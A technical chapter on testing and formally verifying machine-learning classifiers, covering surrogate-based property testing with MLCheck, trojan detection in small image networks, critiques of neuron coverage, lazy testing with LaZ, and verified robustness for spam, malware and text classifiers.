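Exact solvers need a classifier's weights, and three of the four attacks in AutoAttack need its gradients. A company that sells access to a classifier over the internet usually reveals neither, so a customer can only submit inputs and read the answers. A tester can train a surrogate model on those answers, as some attackers do, and run a solver on the surrogate. Any counterexample the solver finds is genuine if the real classifier also gets it wrong, so the tester can check it by submitting it. However, a proof that the surrogate is robust does not show that the real classifier is.

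### Writing the property down

Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, present a tool of the same name for testing classifiers in this way. The user writes a property in Python as assumptions about the input and an assertion about the output. The lines below describe a trojan, which is a hidden weakness that makes a classifier give a class of the attacker's choice whenever the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger:

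```
for f in T:
    Assume('x[f] == t[f]', t, f)
Assert('mut.predict(x) == z', z)
```

Here `mut` is the model under test, `T` lists the trigger's pixels, `t` holds their values and `z` is the attacker's target class. MLCheck translates the assumptions into logic and negates the assertion. For a trigger of two pixels and the target class 4, this gives

x₁ = t₁ and x₂ = t₂ and class(x) ≠ 4

The solver also receives a description of how the surrogate computes class(x).

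A property can also compare two inputs. For example, a fairness property may require that two applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. With four features a, b, c and d, where b is gender, the query is

a₁ = a₂ and b₁ ≠ b₂ and c₁ = c₂ and d₁ = d₂ and class₁ ≠ class₂

This query needs two copies of the surrogate, just as Katz and colleagues needed two copies of a network for global robustness.

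### Search, replay and retrain

MLCheck repeats the following steps until it reaches a limit that the user sets:

1. Label random inputs by running the real model on them, and train a surrogate on the results. The surrogate is either a decision tree or a small neural network, which by default has two hidden layers of ten neurons.
2. Give the surrogate and the negated property to the SMT solver Z3.
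3. If Z3 finds a counterexample, run the real model on it. If the real model also violates the property, save the input as a failing test.
4. If the real model does not violate it, add the input and the real model's answer to the training data. Retrain the surrogate once several such inputs have accumulated.

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, developed an earlier version of this method and illustrate it with a decision tree for bank loans. Income is in thousands of dollars:

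| Length of contract | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| below 10 | below 30 | none |
| below 10 | 30 or more | high |
| 10 or more | below 50 | medium |
| 10 or more | 50 or more | high |

The bank requires that a longer contract never reduces the loan if the income stays the same, which is a monotonicity property. Each row of the table becomes an implication, such as "if the contract is below 10 and the income is at least 30, the loan is high". Z3 then searches for two customers with the same income, where the second has a longer or equal contract but a smaller loan. It finds a pair with an income of 30, where the first has a contract of 9 and a high loan and the second has a contract of 10 and a medium loan.

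If the real model treats these two customers the same way, the pair is a genuine violation. Otherwise the tree was wrong about at least one of them, and both go into the training data with their correct labels. Retraining takes time, so the program first collects more candidates. It excludes values it has already seen, for example by adding the condition that the first contract is not 9, and runs Z3 again.

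A neural surrogate needs one condition per neuron to describe its ReLU. To make the arithmetic easier for Z3, Sharma and colleagues limit the weights to values between −10 and 10 with three decimal places. This rounding does little harm, though it would be a problem in a proof about the real model, because the surrogate is only an approximation and they check every counterexample on the real model.

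If Z3 answers UNSAT, the surrogate satisfies the property, but the real model may not. The fairness experiments by Sharma and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of surrogate. They tested two classifiers that special training methods were supposed to make fair, on two standard data sets about income and credit. The table gives the average number of violations found over 20 runs:

| Classifier | Data set | Tree surrogate | Neural surrogate |
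|---|---|---|---|
| First fair method | Income | 0 | 5.7 |
| First fair method | Credit | 0 | 19.9 |
| Second fair method | Income | 80.9 | 1.3 |
| Second fair method | Credit | 120.9 | 0 |

A tester who had used only the tree would have found nothing wrong with the first method, and one who had used only the neural network would have found nothing wrong with the second method on the credit data. Running both costs little compared with the risk of missing every violation. Sharma and colleagues also compared MLCheck with two specialised fairness testers. In eight of the ten comparisons where all the tools could run, one of MLCheck's two surrogates found the most violations. (They mention only one exception, but their tables show two.)

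### Thirty-two networks with a trojan

For the trojan experiment, Sharma and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels. They used four triggers, each a few pixels with fixed values. One consisted of the first two pixels in the upper left corner and another of the first seven. To plant a trojan, they added "poisoned" images, which contained the trigger and were labeled as the target class, 4 or 5, to the 60,000 training images. The networks had either one hidden layer of 100 neurons or two hidden layers of 64. They tried all 16 combinations of trigger, target class and network shape, each with 1,000 and with 10,000 poisoned images.

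They compared MLCheck with two other methods. Hypothesis is a Python tool for property-based testing, which generates random inputs and checks a property that the user has written. Adaptive random testing also generates random candidates, but at each step it keeps the one furthest from all earlier tests, so that the tests spread out. The table shows how often each method found a violation in 20 runs per combination:

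| Method | 1,000 poisoned images | 10,000 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Neural surrogate | every run, all 16 combinations | every run, all 16 combinations |
| Adaptive random testing | every run for 9, some runs for 4, never for 3 | never |
| Tree surrogate | some runs for 4 (20% at most), never for 12 | never |
| Hypothesis | stopped with an error | stopped with an error |

More poisoned images make the trigger more reliable, so it fails on fewer images. Random testing then stops finding these failures, as it did with the two-neuron classifier when violations covered only a tiny part of the square. The solver can still find them because it calculates where the surrogate's output changes.

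Hypothesis typically ran for about 40 minutes and then reported that it could not satisfy the assumptions. Sharma and colleagues suspect that 100 input values were too many for it. A simpler explanation may be that random images rarely satisfy the assumption. If each pixel has 256 levels, a random image has a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing a given two-pixel trigger and practically no chance of containing a seven-pixel one. A generator that wrote the trigger into every image would avoid the problem, so the failure is weak evidence about property-based testing in general.

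MLCheck has an option that keeps counterexamples within the range of values in the training data, but Sharma and colleagues ran all their experiments with it off, including those in which the neural surrogate got a perfect score. Z3 could therefore choose pixel values that no image contains, and a network's answers on such inputs are often arbitrary. Some of the surrogate's lead over random testing may come from these inputs. Even with the option on, a counterexample would not have to look like a digit.

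Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the method works for image classifiers in general, because the solver, Z3, could not handle thousands of pixels. The depth of the model under test matters less, since Z3 checks only the much simpler surrogate.

### What a violation means, and what a defender would ask

The trojan property holds only if every image with the trigger gets the target class. A counterexample is an image that contains the trigger but gets a different class, so it shows only that the trigger sometimes fails. If a trigger works on 999 of 1,000 images, the property is false, but the trojan is still very effective. In the experiment, all 32 networks violated the property, although Sharma and colleagues had planted a trojan in every one.

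Knowing how often the trigger works would be more useful. Sharma and colleagues took their image set from Baluta and colleagues, whose method estimates how many inputs violate a property instead of searching for just one.

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger and wants to establish that no effective one exists. Let x ⊕ t be the image x with the trigger t pasted over it, and let D be a set of test images that do not belong to class z. The defender's property is then

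for every trigger t of at most k pixels: class(x ⊕ t) ≠ z for at least one x in D

One can check it separately for each class z. The negated property asks for a single trigger that works on all n images in D:

class(x₁ ⊕ t) = z and class(x₂ ⊕ t) = z and … and class(xₙ ⊕ t) = z

The solver needs n copies of the network, all with the same unknown trigger. SAT now means that the solver has found a trigger that works on every image in D, and UNSAT means that no permitted trigger does. A trigger that works on most images is also dangerous, so a stricter check would search for one that produces the target class on, say, at least 90 of 100 images.

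The limit k has to be small. With k = 100, the trigger could replace a whole 10 by 10 image with a picture of a "4", and any accurate classifier would violate the property. The trigger's position also matters, because there are 4,950 ways to choose two pixels from 100 and about 16 billion ways to choose seven. Restricting the search to compact patches would leave far fewer cases. An attacker may not have planted the trigger that the solver finds, since a network without a trojan may have the same kind of weakness.

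A surrogate is of little use for checking this property. It learns from random inputs, which almost never contain the trigger, so it is unlikely to reproduce the trojan. Replaying counterexamples corrects the surrogate where it predicts a violation that the real model doesn't have, but it cannot reveal a trigger that doesn't change the surrogate's output. The defender needs the network's weights or other information about what the network should do.

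### Comparing a network with its trusted original

In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) consider a defender who trains a network and uploads it to a cloud service, which may secretly replace it with a trojaned version. After that, the defender can only submit inputs and read the class probabilities. Docena and colleagues use Z3 to find a "sensitive sample", an input on which the original and a trojaned copy give clearly different probabilities. The method does not find the trigger, and the sample need not contain it.

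Ideally, the sample would expose every possible trojan, but such a query would range over all manipulated networks and be very hard to solve. Docena and colleagues therefore assume a typical attack that raises some of the weights leading to the output and leaves the rest unchanged or lowers them. If aᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th neuron in the last hidden layer and δᵢ is the change in its weight, the output score changes by

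δ₁·a₁(x) + δ₂·a₂(x) + … + δₙ·aₙ(x)

The solver looks for an x that makes this sum at least 1.

They tested the method on a network with 60 hidden neurons that distinguishes Belgian stop signs from speed-limit signs in images of 14 by 14 pixels. The solver, Z3, started from a picture of a speed-limit sign and had to find a sample that the original network still classified as one. An increase of 1 in the score would raise the probability of "stop" from 0.8% to 2.1%. After about a minute, Z3 found a sample on which the trojaned copy's answer differed from the original's by 7.44 percentage points. Storing the weights with a different numerical precision changed the answer by less than 0.001 points, so a threshold of one point separated the attack from harmless rounding.

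Larger networks caused the usual problem with ReLUs. Docena and colleagues therefore ran the training images through the network and counted how often each neuron was on. Their search then works as follows:

1. Fix every neuron in its more frequent state, on or off, which makes the network linear.
2. Ask Z3 for a sensitive sample under these restrictions. Any sample it finds is also valid for the full network.
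3. If it finds none, free the neuron whose state was least predictable and ask again.

If one neuron was on for 377 of 1,000 images and another for all 1,000, the search frees the first long before the second. The search starts with one likely piece of the query and enlarges it, unlike branch and bound, which starts with the whole query and divides it. If no earlier step succeeds, the last query covers the whole network, so the search is complete in principle.

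Z3 solved five of six network sizes with this procedure and two without it. The largest network it solved with the procedure had 120 hidden neurons and took 36 seconds. It ran out of resources on the sixth, which had 180 hidden neurons. On the smallest network, the procedure was slower than a direct query (111 seconds compared with 71) because the first five attempts failed.

A sensitive sample works like a test. A large difference shows that someone has changed the network, but a small one does not guarantee that the network is intact, because the attacker may have changed the weights in a way the defender did not assume. Docena and colleagues also mention Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that needs no trusted original. It searches for the smallest trigger for each class and flags a possible trojan if one class needs a much smaller trigger than the others. This is closer to the defender's property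 above, and comparing classes helps account for weaknesses that even a clean network has.

### Tests that aim to activate every neuron

None of these searches tells a tester when enough tests have run. In ordinary software testing, one common measure is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because almost any input executes all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input often reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

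neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It follows the gradient to change the input so that one network disagrees with the others and a neuron that no earlier test activated becomes active. It treats disagreement as a sign of error, so no person has to check the answers. For example, it found that a network for self-driving cars steered left on one road image but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. It misses errors that all the networks share.

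Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 networks, including image classifiers and malware detectors, with 132,057 neurons in total. On a laptop, it took less than a second on average to find an input that caused an error. Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. These figures show that the tool raises coverage, but not that the coverage term helped it find errors, because it also searched for disagreement directly.

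*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a solver to raise test coverage. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the method alternates between running the network on actual inputs and reasoning about it with formulas. Each coverage goal is a formula, such as "some test activates this neuron". The method runs the existing tests, picks the one that comes closest to an unmet goal, and uses the solver to change that test until it meets the goal. When coverage is high enough, the method separately checks for pairs of nearby inputs that the network assigns to different classes.

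The solver's task is much easier here than in verification, because running the network on one input already gives an on/off pattern. The solver can keep most of that pattern, change the target neuron and look for an input that fits. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this step as a linear program, which considers only one pattern and keeps the new input as close as possible to the old one.

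According to Sun and colleagues, their tool DeepConcolic has some practical advantages over DeepXplore. It needs only one network, can start from a single input, and accepts different coverage goals without a new algorithm for each. They report high coverage and a significant number of adversarial examples.

### Whether coverage predicts faults

The two-neuron classifier shows how tests with full neuron coverage can miss an error. Its hidden values are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its margin is c − h1 − h2. Both neurons are off at the input (−0.5, 0). The nearest input in L∞ distance at which h1 is at least 0.1 and h2 stays off is (−0.2, 0.3). With h1 and h2 swapped, it is (−0.2, −0.3). Each of these two tests activates one neuron, so together they reach 100% neuron coverage.

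With c = 1.5, the margin at both tests is 1.4, although about 14% of the square violates the property. With c = 2.5, the property holds and the same two tests again give 100% coverage, so coverage cannot distinguish the faulty classifier from the robust one. Stricter coverage goals don't solve the problem. A tester could require all four on/off patterns and meet the goal with (−0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), where the lowest margin is still 0.5. In an ordinary program, a fault often affects most inputs that reach a certain line. Here, only some of the inputs in each pattern violate the property, and a test can activate a neuron slightly without finding a violation.

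Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage on trained networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to existing attacks that rewards activating more neurons, then compared the resulting sets of tests. Sets with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, contained inputs that were less natural and were more biased towards particular classes. This contradicts the assumption that raising coverage makes a set of tests better.

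Defenders of coverage can reply that Pei and colleagues never relied on it alone. They wrote that high coverage by itself may not produce many errors, and that searching only for disagreement may keep finding the same fault in different forms. On this view, coverage is meant to make the tests more varied, which is reasonable but doesn't justify treating a coverage figure as evidence of robustness. Sun and colleagues come close to doing so when they describe coverage as a proxy for confidence in a network's safety.

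After this criticism, *RobOT* (2021) still described most methods for testing deep networks as based on neuron coverage or its variants. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, object that coverage does not correspond to changes that are meaningful to people, such as blur or brightness, and does not show how such changes interact. The evidence so far supports using coverage at most to generate varied tests. A tester who wants to know whether a robustness property holds learns more from the lowest margin found than from the share of neurons activated.

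### Fewer model calls for the same tests

Arif and colleagues test combinations of meaningful changes directly. Three kinds of change at six levels of severity each, including zero, give 216 combinations, and each requires running the model on a whole set of images. Their tool tests the 91 combinations that involve at most two changes and predicts the results for the other 125.

The tool trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the measured results because changes can interact. For example, a lane detector may handle fog alone and motion blur alone but fail when both occur. If the changes acted independently, their scores could be multiplied, so a model that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes would be correct on 50.4% under all three. Across five classification tasks, the tool needed 60–80% fewer model runs and estimated overall robustness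 with an error of less than 7%. These scores are averages over images under specified changes, so they don't measure robustness against an attacker who chooses the worst change for each image.

Another way to save model runs is to skip those that cannot affect a test's result. *Specifying and Testing K-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduced Nomos, a tool that tests properties involving several runs of a model. The user states what must hold before and after the runs, and Nomos generates the inputs and checks the results. Nomos skips none of the model calls in a test, so testing is slow and can be expensive if the provider charges per call.

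Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, extended Nomos with a tool called LaZ. Before each call to the model, LaZ computes the range of results still possible. It does this by applying interval arithmetic to the test program instead of the network. If the property is already certain to hold or fail, LaZ skips the remaining calls.

One example is a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The property requires at least as many successful landings from an easier starting point as from a harder one, in ten attempts each. Suppose that after 15 of the 20 runs, the program has landed six times from the harder start and twice from the easier one. Three easier attempts remain, so the easier total can reach at most five. The property has already failed, so LaZ skips the last five runs.

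The order of the calls can also affect how many are needed. One property for handwritten digits requires that if the model labels a blurred image correctly, it also labels the original correctly. If the first call shows that the model labels the original correctly, the property holds however the model labels the blurred image. With this order, an accurate model almost never needs the second call. LaZ tries the possible orders on a small share of the tests and uses the fastest for the rest.

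Isychev and colleagues tested 32 properties of models for tabular data, images, speech, text and control tasks, with 1,000 tests per run. LaZ found the same number of violations as Nomos. It skipped a median of 30% of the model calls (at most 47%) and ran a median of 33% more tests per second (at most 60%). For one property, it was 2% slower than Nomos. The analysis took a third of the testing time for the small digit classifier, but less than a tenth for the hotel-review classifier and both control tasks.

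Whether LaZ can skip a model call depends on the form of the property. If local robustness requires the same class for x and x′, LaZ cannot skip either call within a single test, because the answer for one input does not determine whether the two agree. If the property requires the correct class for x′ only when the model labels x correctly, it has the same form as the blurred-digit property. LaZ can then run the model on x′ first and skip x whenever the answer for x′ is correct.

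## Spam, malware and text filters

Spammers and malware authors change whatever is easiest to change, by as much as they like, as long as the message still reaches a reader or the program still runs. A limit of 8/255 per number is therefore a poor description of their changes. Local robustness also covers only inputs near known examples, while attackers keep producing malware that resembles none of them. For this reason, Chen, Liao and colleagues trained classifiers whose properties hold for every possible input in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021).

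Such a classifier does not read a web page or a Twitter account directly. A program first reduces it to a list of numbers called features, such as an account's age in days or the share of its tweets that contain a link. From these features x the classifier computes a single score s(x), and it answers "malicious" if the score is at least 0. Its confidence in that answer is

confidence(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)))

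A score of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, and a score of 3.89 gives 98%.

### Cheap and costly features

Chen and colleagues call a feature low-cost if an attacker can set it to any value without much time, effort or money. All other features are high-cost. They sorted the features of three data sets in this way:

| Data set | Size | Features | Low-cost features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking websites | 4,000 | 7 | 1 |
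| Twitter spam accounts | 40,000 | 15 | 8 |
| Spam links on Twitter | 422,672 | 25 | 4 |

A cryptojacking website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only one of the features used to detect these sites is easy for an attacker to change. It records whether the page uses a hash function (a routine that mining needs) from a known list, and the attacker can evade it by renaming the function. The feature for WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers, is harder to evade because mining would be slower without it. For spam links, the features that are easy to change, such as the number of hashtags, describe the tweets. Most of the features that are hard to change describe the chain of servers through which the link redirects a visitor. Criminals buy and resell this traffic among themselves, so a single attacker has little control over the chain.

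To find out what attackers pay for Twitter accounts, Chen and colleagues analysed 6,125 offers on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. The price also rose with the number of followers. They therefore treat name length as cheap only from five characters upwards, and the number of followers as expensive. The other cheap features are the length of the profile description and six figures about the account's tweets.

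### Five properties for every input

Each property compares two inputs, x and x′, and must hold for all pairs that fit the description in the second column:

| Property | How x′ differs from x | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | one chosen feature is larger | s(x′) ≥ s(x) |
| Stability | one chosen feature has any other value | the scores differ by at most c |
| High confidence | cheap features have any other values | if confidence(x) ≥ δ, then s(x′) ≥ 0 |
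| Redundancy | cheap features have any other values, but at least one group of them is unchanged | if confidence(x) ≥ δ, then s(x′) ≥ 0 |
| Small neighbourhood | every feature may move by up to ε standard deviations | the scores differ by at most c·ε |

Monotonicity blocks attacks that pad a malicious object with harmless material, like the PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues, in which the attacker could only add content. If every feature is a count and a higher count never lowers the suspicion score, padding cannot lower the score either. Other features need the opposite rule. For example, more followers must never raise an account's score, so a spammer can only use this feature to lower the score by buying followers. Sharma and Wehrheim searched for violations of monotonicity in models they could only query, whereas here a solver proves that there are none.

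Stability limits how much an attacker can change a classifier's score by altering any one easy-to-change feature. If the classifier is stable with c = 8 for the share of tweets with links, a spammer who stops posting links lowers the score by at most 8.

Under the high-confidence property, an attacker who changes features that are easy to alter can reverse a classification only if the classifier was unsure of it. For example, if the classifier is 98% confident that a website mines cryptocurrency, renaming the hash function must not change the "malicious" classification. For the two Twitter data sets, Chen and colleagues weakened the property so that it covers a change to any one of these features but not to several at once.

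Redundancy means that an attacker must change more than one kind of feature to evade the classifier. Chen and colleagues group eight account features that are easy for spammers to change into four pairs: the lengths of the name and profile, the total and daily numbers of tweets, two measures of links, and two measures of mentions of other users. When the classifier is 98% confident that an account sends spam, changing the features in only one pair must not change the account's classification.

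The small-neighbourhood property is closest to the L∞ budgets used for images. It measures each change in standard deviations because the features have different scales. A budget of 10 would be tiny for a follower count but enormous for a ratio between 0 and 1.

### A tree ensemble as an integer program

The starting point for these classifiers is an ensemble of decision trees, which security products often use in place of neural networks. A tree asks a series of questions that compare a feature with a threshold, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf with a number. The ensemble adds up one number from each tree to get the score. A filter for Twitter accounts might consist of this one small tree:

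- If under 30% of the tweets contain links, the score is −2.
- Otherwise, if the account has under 1,000 followers, the score is 3.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.5.

Each question becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1. Let p be 1 if the share of links is below 30%, and let q be 1 if the account has under 1,000 followers. Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 when the account ends up there:

l1 = p

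l2 ≤ 1 − p, l2 ≤ q, l2 ≥ q − p

l3 = 1 − l1 − l2

score = −2·l1 + 3·l2 + 0.5·l3

Checking that the share of links is stable with c = 4 requires two copies of these lines, the second with p′, l1′, l2′ and l3′. The number of followers must stay the same, so q′ = q. The solver then searches for two scores that differ by more than 4. It finds q = 1, p = 0 and p′ = 1, which give scores of 3 and −2. Any account with under 1,000 followers that cuts its links from 50% to 10% is therefore a counterexample. With more followers, the scores would be 0.5 and −2, which differ by only 2.5.

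When the trees compare one feature with several thresholds, the variables for those thresholds must be ordered. For example, a share of links below 20% is also below 30%, so the variable for 20% must not exceed the one for 30%. The trees' output depends only on which side of each threshold the features lie, so the program needs only 0/1 variables, whereas the MILP encoding of a ReLU network also contains continuous variables. The program also needs no starting example, so it can cover all inputs at once. Ten trees that each make up to five comparisons in a row have at most 310 thresholds and 320 leaves.

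Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had earlier applied MILP to tree ensembles in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016). They fixed one input and used a solver to find the nearest input with a different class, as Tjeng and colleagues later did for neural networks. The solver doesn't need a gradient, so this works on trees, which have none for an attacker to follow. On a handwritten-digit task, both boosted trees and random forests, the two usual kinds of tree ensemble, were extremely easy to evade. Adversarial training made the boosted trees harder to evade without lowering their accuracy. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Kantchelian and colleagues did not train until a solver could prove a property for all inputs.

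### Training against the solver's counterexamples

Chen and colleagues allow slightly more general classifiers than trees. Theirs are lists of rules of the form "if all these conditions hold, add R to the score", and the rules need not fit together into a tree. Training alternates between making the classifier more accurate and repairing it:

1. Add a tree with XGBoost, a standard program for training tree ensembles, and turn its leaves into rules.
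2. Ask the solver, Gurobi, for a pair of inputs that violates one of the required properties. If it proves that no such pair exists, go back to step 1, or stop if the ensemble has its planned size.
3. Turn the pair into a constraint on the rules' values.
4. Retrain for one pass through the data under all constraints collected so far, and go back to step 2.

In a small example with two features, the solver finds that a website with WebAssembly and one web worker (a background process in the browser) gets a higher score than the same website with three workers. More workers should look more suspicious, so this violates monotonicity. The first website triggers only a rule with the value R1 and the second only a rule with the value R2, so the new constraint is R1 ≤ R2. This constraint rules out this counterexample and every other pair of websites that triggers the same two rules.

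Step 4 relies on gradients, which rules with hard thresholds do not have, so during retraining the program replaces each threshold with a steep but smooth curve. It restores the hard thresholds before calling the solver again, so the proof applies to the classifier that will run. Thresholds can move during retraining, and new violations can appear. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier still violates stability after one round and needs more rounds.

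The constraints may eventually contradict each other, in which case the program stops without returning a classifier. Any classifier it does return has been proven to satisfy the properties. Chen and colleagues obtained one in all 15 of their experiments. For comparison, they trained neural networks with PGD attacks on local versions of the same properties. On the spam links, PGD then found violations of the global property in all these networks.

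The proofs make training much slower. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost. Most of the training time with proofs went into finding counterexamples. Chen and colleagues shortened the search by building the first few trees without any cheap features, because no change to a cheap feature can affect those trees.

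### The cost in missed spam and false alarms

Two rates measure a filter's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Each cell below gives the first rate and then the second, in percent:

| Proven property | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
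| Monotonicity | 100 / 0.3 | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 |
| Stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| High confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
| Redundancy | – | 85.5 / 3.2 | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 100 / 0.3 | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 |
| All of the above | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | – |

Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for cryptojacking with a single property. But proving all the cryptojacking properties together raises false alarms about tenfold, and the high-confidence property for spam links raises them from 150 to 540 per 10,000 harmless links. At that rate, a filter that sees mostly harmless links would probably be unusable without a second check. For spam accounts, the five properties together raise the share of spam that gets through from 13.0% to 18.4%.

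On the spam links, leaving out the features that attackers can easily change worked less well than enforcing the high-confidence property. An ordinary tree ensemble without those features caught 79.9% of the spam, while the classifier with the property used them and caught 97.6%. For monotonicity alone, XGBoost has a built-in option that needs less computation than the solver loop. It reached 86.7 / 2.7 on the accounts and 99.4 / 1.7 on the links. The loop's extra computation is worthwhile for properties that have no such specialised method.

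Stricter stability constants reduce accuracy more. When Chen and colleagues lowered the constant for the accounts from 8 to 2, the true positive rate fell from 86.0% to 83.3%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

It is hard to tell how much protection some of these constants give. With c = 8, a change to one cheap feature is certain to leave an account classified as spam only if its score is at least 8, which means a confidence of 99.97%. The corresponding figure for the small-neighbourhood property on spam links is a score of 15. (For cryptojacking, Chen and colleagues say that this property limits the change in the score to 0.01, but their constants of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.1.)

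A deeper problem is that every property except monotonicity depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 changes none of a classifier's answers, but it shrinks the differences between scores, which makes stability and the small-neighbourhood property easy to satisfy. It also keeps the confidence close to 50%, so the high-confidence and redundancy properties hold because no input reaches 98%.

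Something like this happened with the cryptojacking classifier. All seven features had to be stable with c = 0.1, so even changing all of them moves the score by at most 0.7. Since some websites score below 0, no website can score above 0.7, which is a confidence of 67%. The high-confidence property therefore holds only because no website reaches its 98% threshold. Training normally works against such a narrow range of scores, because it rewards confident correct answers. Still, the property protects only detections made with at least 98% confidence, so its usefulness depends on what share of real attacks the classifier detects at that level.

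### From features back to working programs

All these proofs are about lists of features, but an attacker has to change an actual account or program, and many lists don't match any real one. For example, no account can have posted fewer tweets in total than it posts on an average day. A proof that also covers impossible lists is still valid for the possible ones, but requiring robustness on both may make the classifier less accurate.

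The opposite mismatch, in which one action changes several features, is more dangerous. If a spammer posts a few hundred harmless tweets, the total and daily numbers of tweets rise, while the share with links and the share mentioning other users fall. This affects three of the four pairs in the redundancy property, which protects only against changes within one pair. The high-confidence property for accounts doesn't apply, because it allows for only one changed feature. Monotonicity even helps the spammer, since a smaller share of links must never make an account look more suspicious. Padding with harmless content is harmless only when the features are counts, and many useful features are shares or averages.

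Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) study this gap in general in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The "problem space" contains the real objects, such as Android apps, and the feature space contains their descriptions. An attacker who computes the ideal change to the features usually cannot convert the result back into a program. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore require that an attack use only changes available to the attacker, and that the altered program keep its original behavior, look plausible and survive any clean-up the defender applies first. Such changes also alter features the attacker did not mean to touch. Their attack transplants code from harmless apps into malware, and it evaded both a well-known Android malware detector and a hardened version of it. Chen and colleagues count such transplants among the insertion attacks that monotonicity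 can block.

Standard robustness queries fit malware even less well. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, applied neural-network verifiers to two kinds of malware classifier and asked which changes are meaningful for the original file. The first kind uses BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs, each described by 2,381 features. One feature, which is either 0 or 1, records whether a program contains a debugging section, so raising it by 0.1 does not correspond to any file. Another 2,091 features come from hashing, which scrambles its input, so editing a file usually cannot shift one of them by a small chosen amount. The features also have very different ranges, some from 0 to 1 and others up to billions. Robinette and colleagues therefore treated the types of feature separately and chose the size of the change to fit each range.

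The second kind of classifier turns the program into a picture. Each byte has a value from 0 to 255 and becomes a grey pixel of that brightness. Programs from the same malware family often produce similar patterns. A change of 2/255 in a pixel is invisible but can drastically change what the program does. On ordinary PC processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if the two values are equal" and 117 "jump if they are not", so a difference of one brightness level reverses a decision. Nearly all the pictures within such a budget therefore belong to programs that crash or behave differently. An attacker can also insert a block of harmless bytes near the beginning of the program. This shifts everything after the block and puts the new picture far outside the budget, although the malware still works.

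The 2025 edition of the annual verification competition included a malware benchmark called MalBeWare. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list networks with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. The results for its 150 queries were as follows:

| Verifier | Proven | Counterexample found | Undecided |
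|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 127 | 19 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 121 | 18 | 11 |
| nnenum | 125 | 12 | 13 |
| CORA | 88 | 9 | 53 |
| NNV | 49 | 4 | 97 |

Verifiers can therefore handle malware classifiers of this size, but it is unclear whether the proofs would hinder a malware author. The organisers had not received a description of the benchmark when they published their report, so it does not list the changes that the queries allow. The number of inputs is consistent with pictures of 64 by 64 bytes, like those that Robinette and colleagues used. If the queries allow only small changes in brightness, the 131 proofs cover hardly any of the changes that an attacker would make.

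### Boxes around paraphrases

Text raises a similar difficulty because 0.01 cannot be added to a word. The safeNLP benchmark gets round this by checking points that represent sentences. Sentence-BERT, a language model, first turns each sentence into a point with 30 numerical coordinates, and a small network with 128 ReLUs then sorts the points into two classes. The benchmark has two such networks. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this, and the other screens medical queries.

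The makers of the benchmark took each sentence of the positive class and generated variants with the same meaning. They changed characters and words by rule and had the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. Next they drew the smallest box that contains all the variants' points. In every dimension, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value among the variants:

for every point z with lowᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ highᵢ in all 30 dimensions: class(z) = positive

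A box like this fits language better than a fixed ε because it is wide in the directions where paraphrases differ and narrow in the others. The benchmark has 1,080 boxes, and a verifier gets 20 seconds for each. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all of them, proving robustness in 433 and finding counterexamples in the other 647, although the benchmark's makers had trained both networks with PGD attacks inside such boxes. The benchmark remains in use, and Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 entrant that ran on both safeNLP and MalBeWare.

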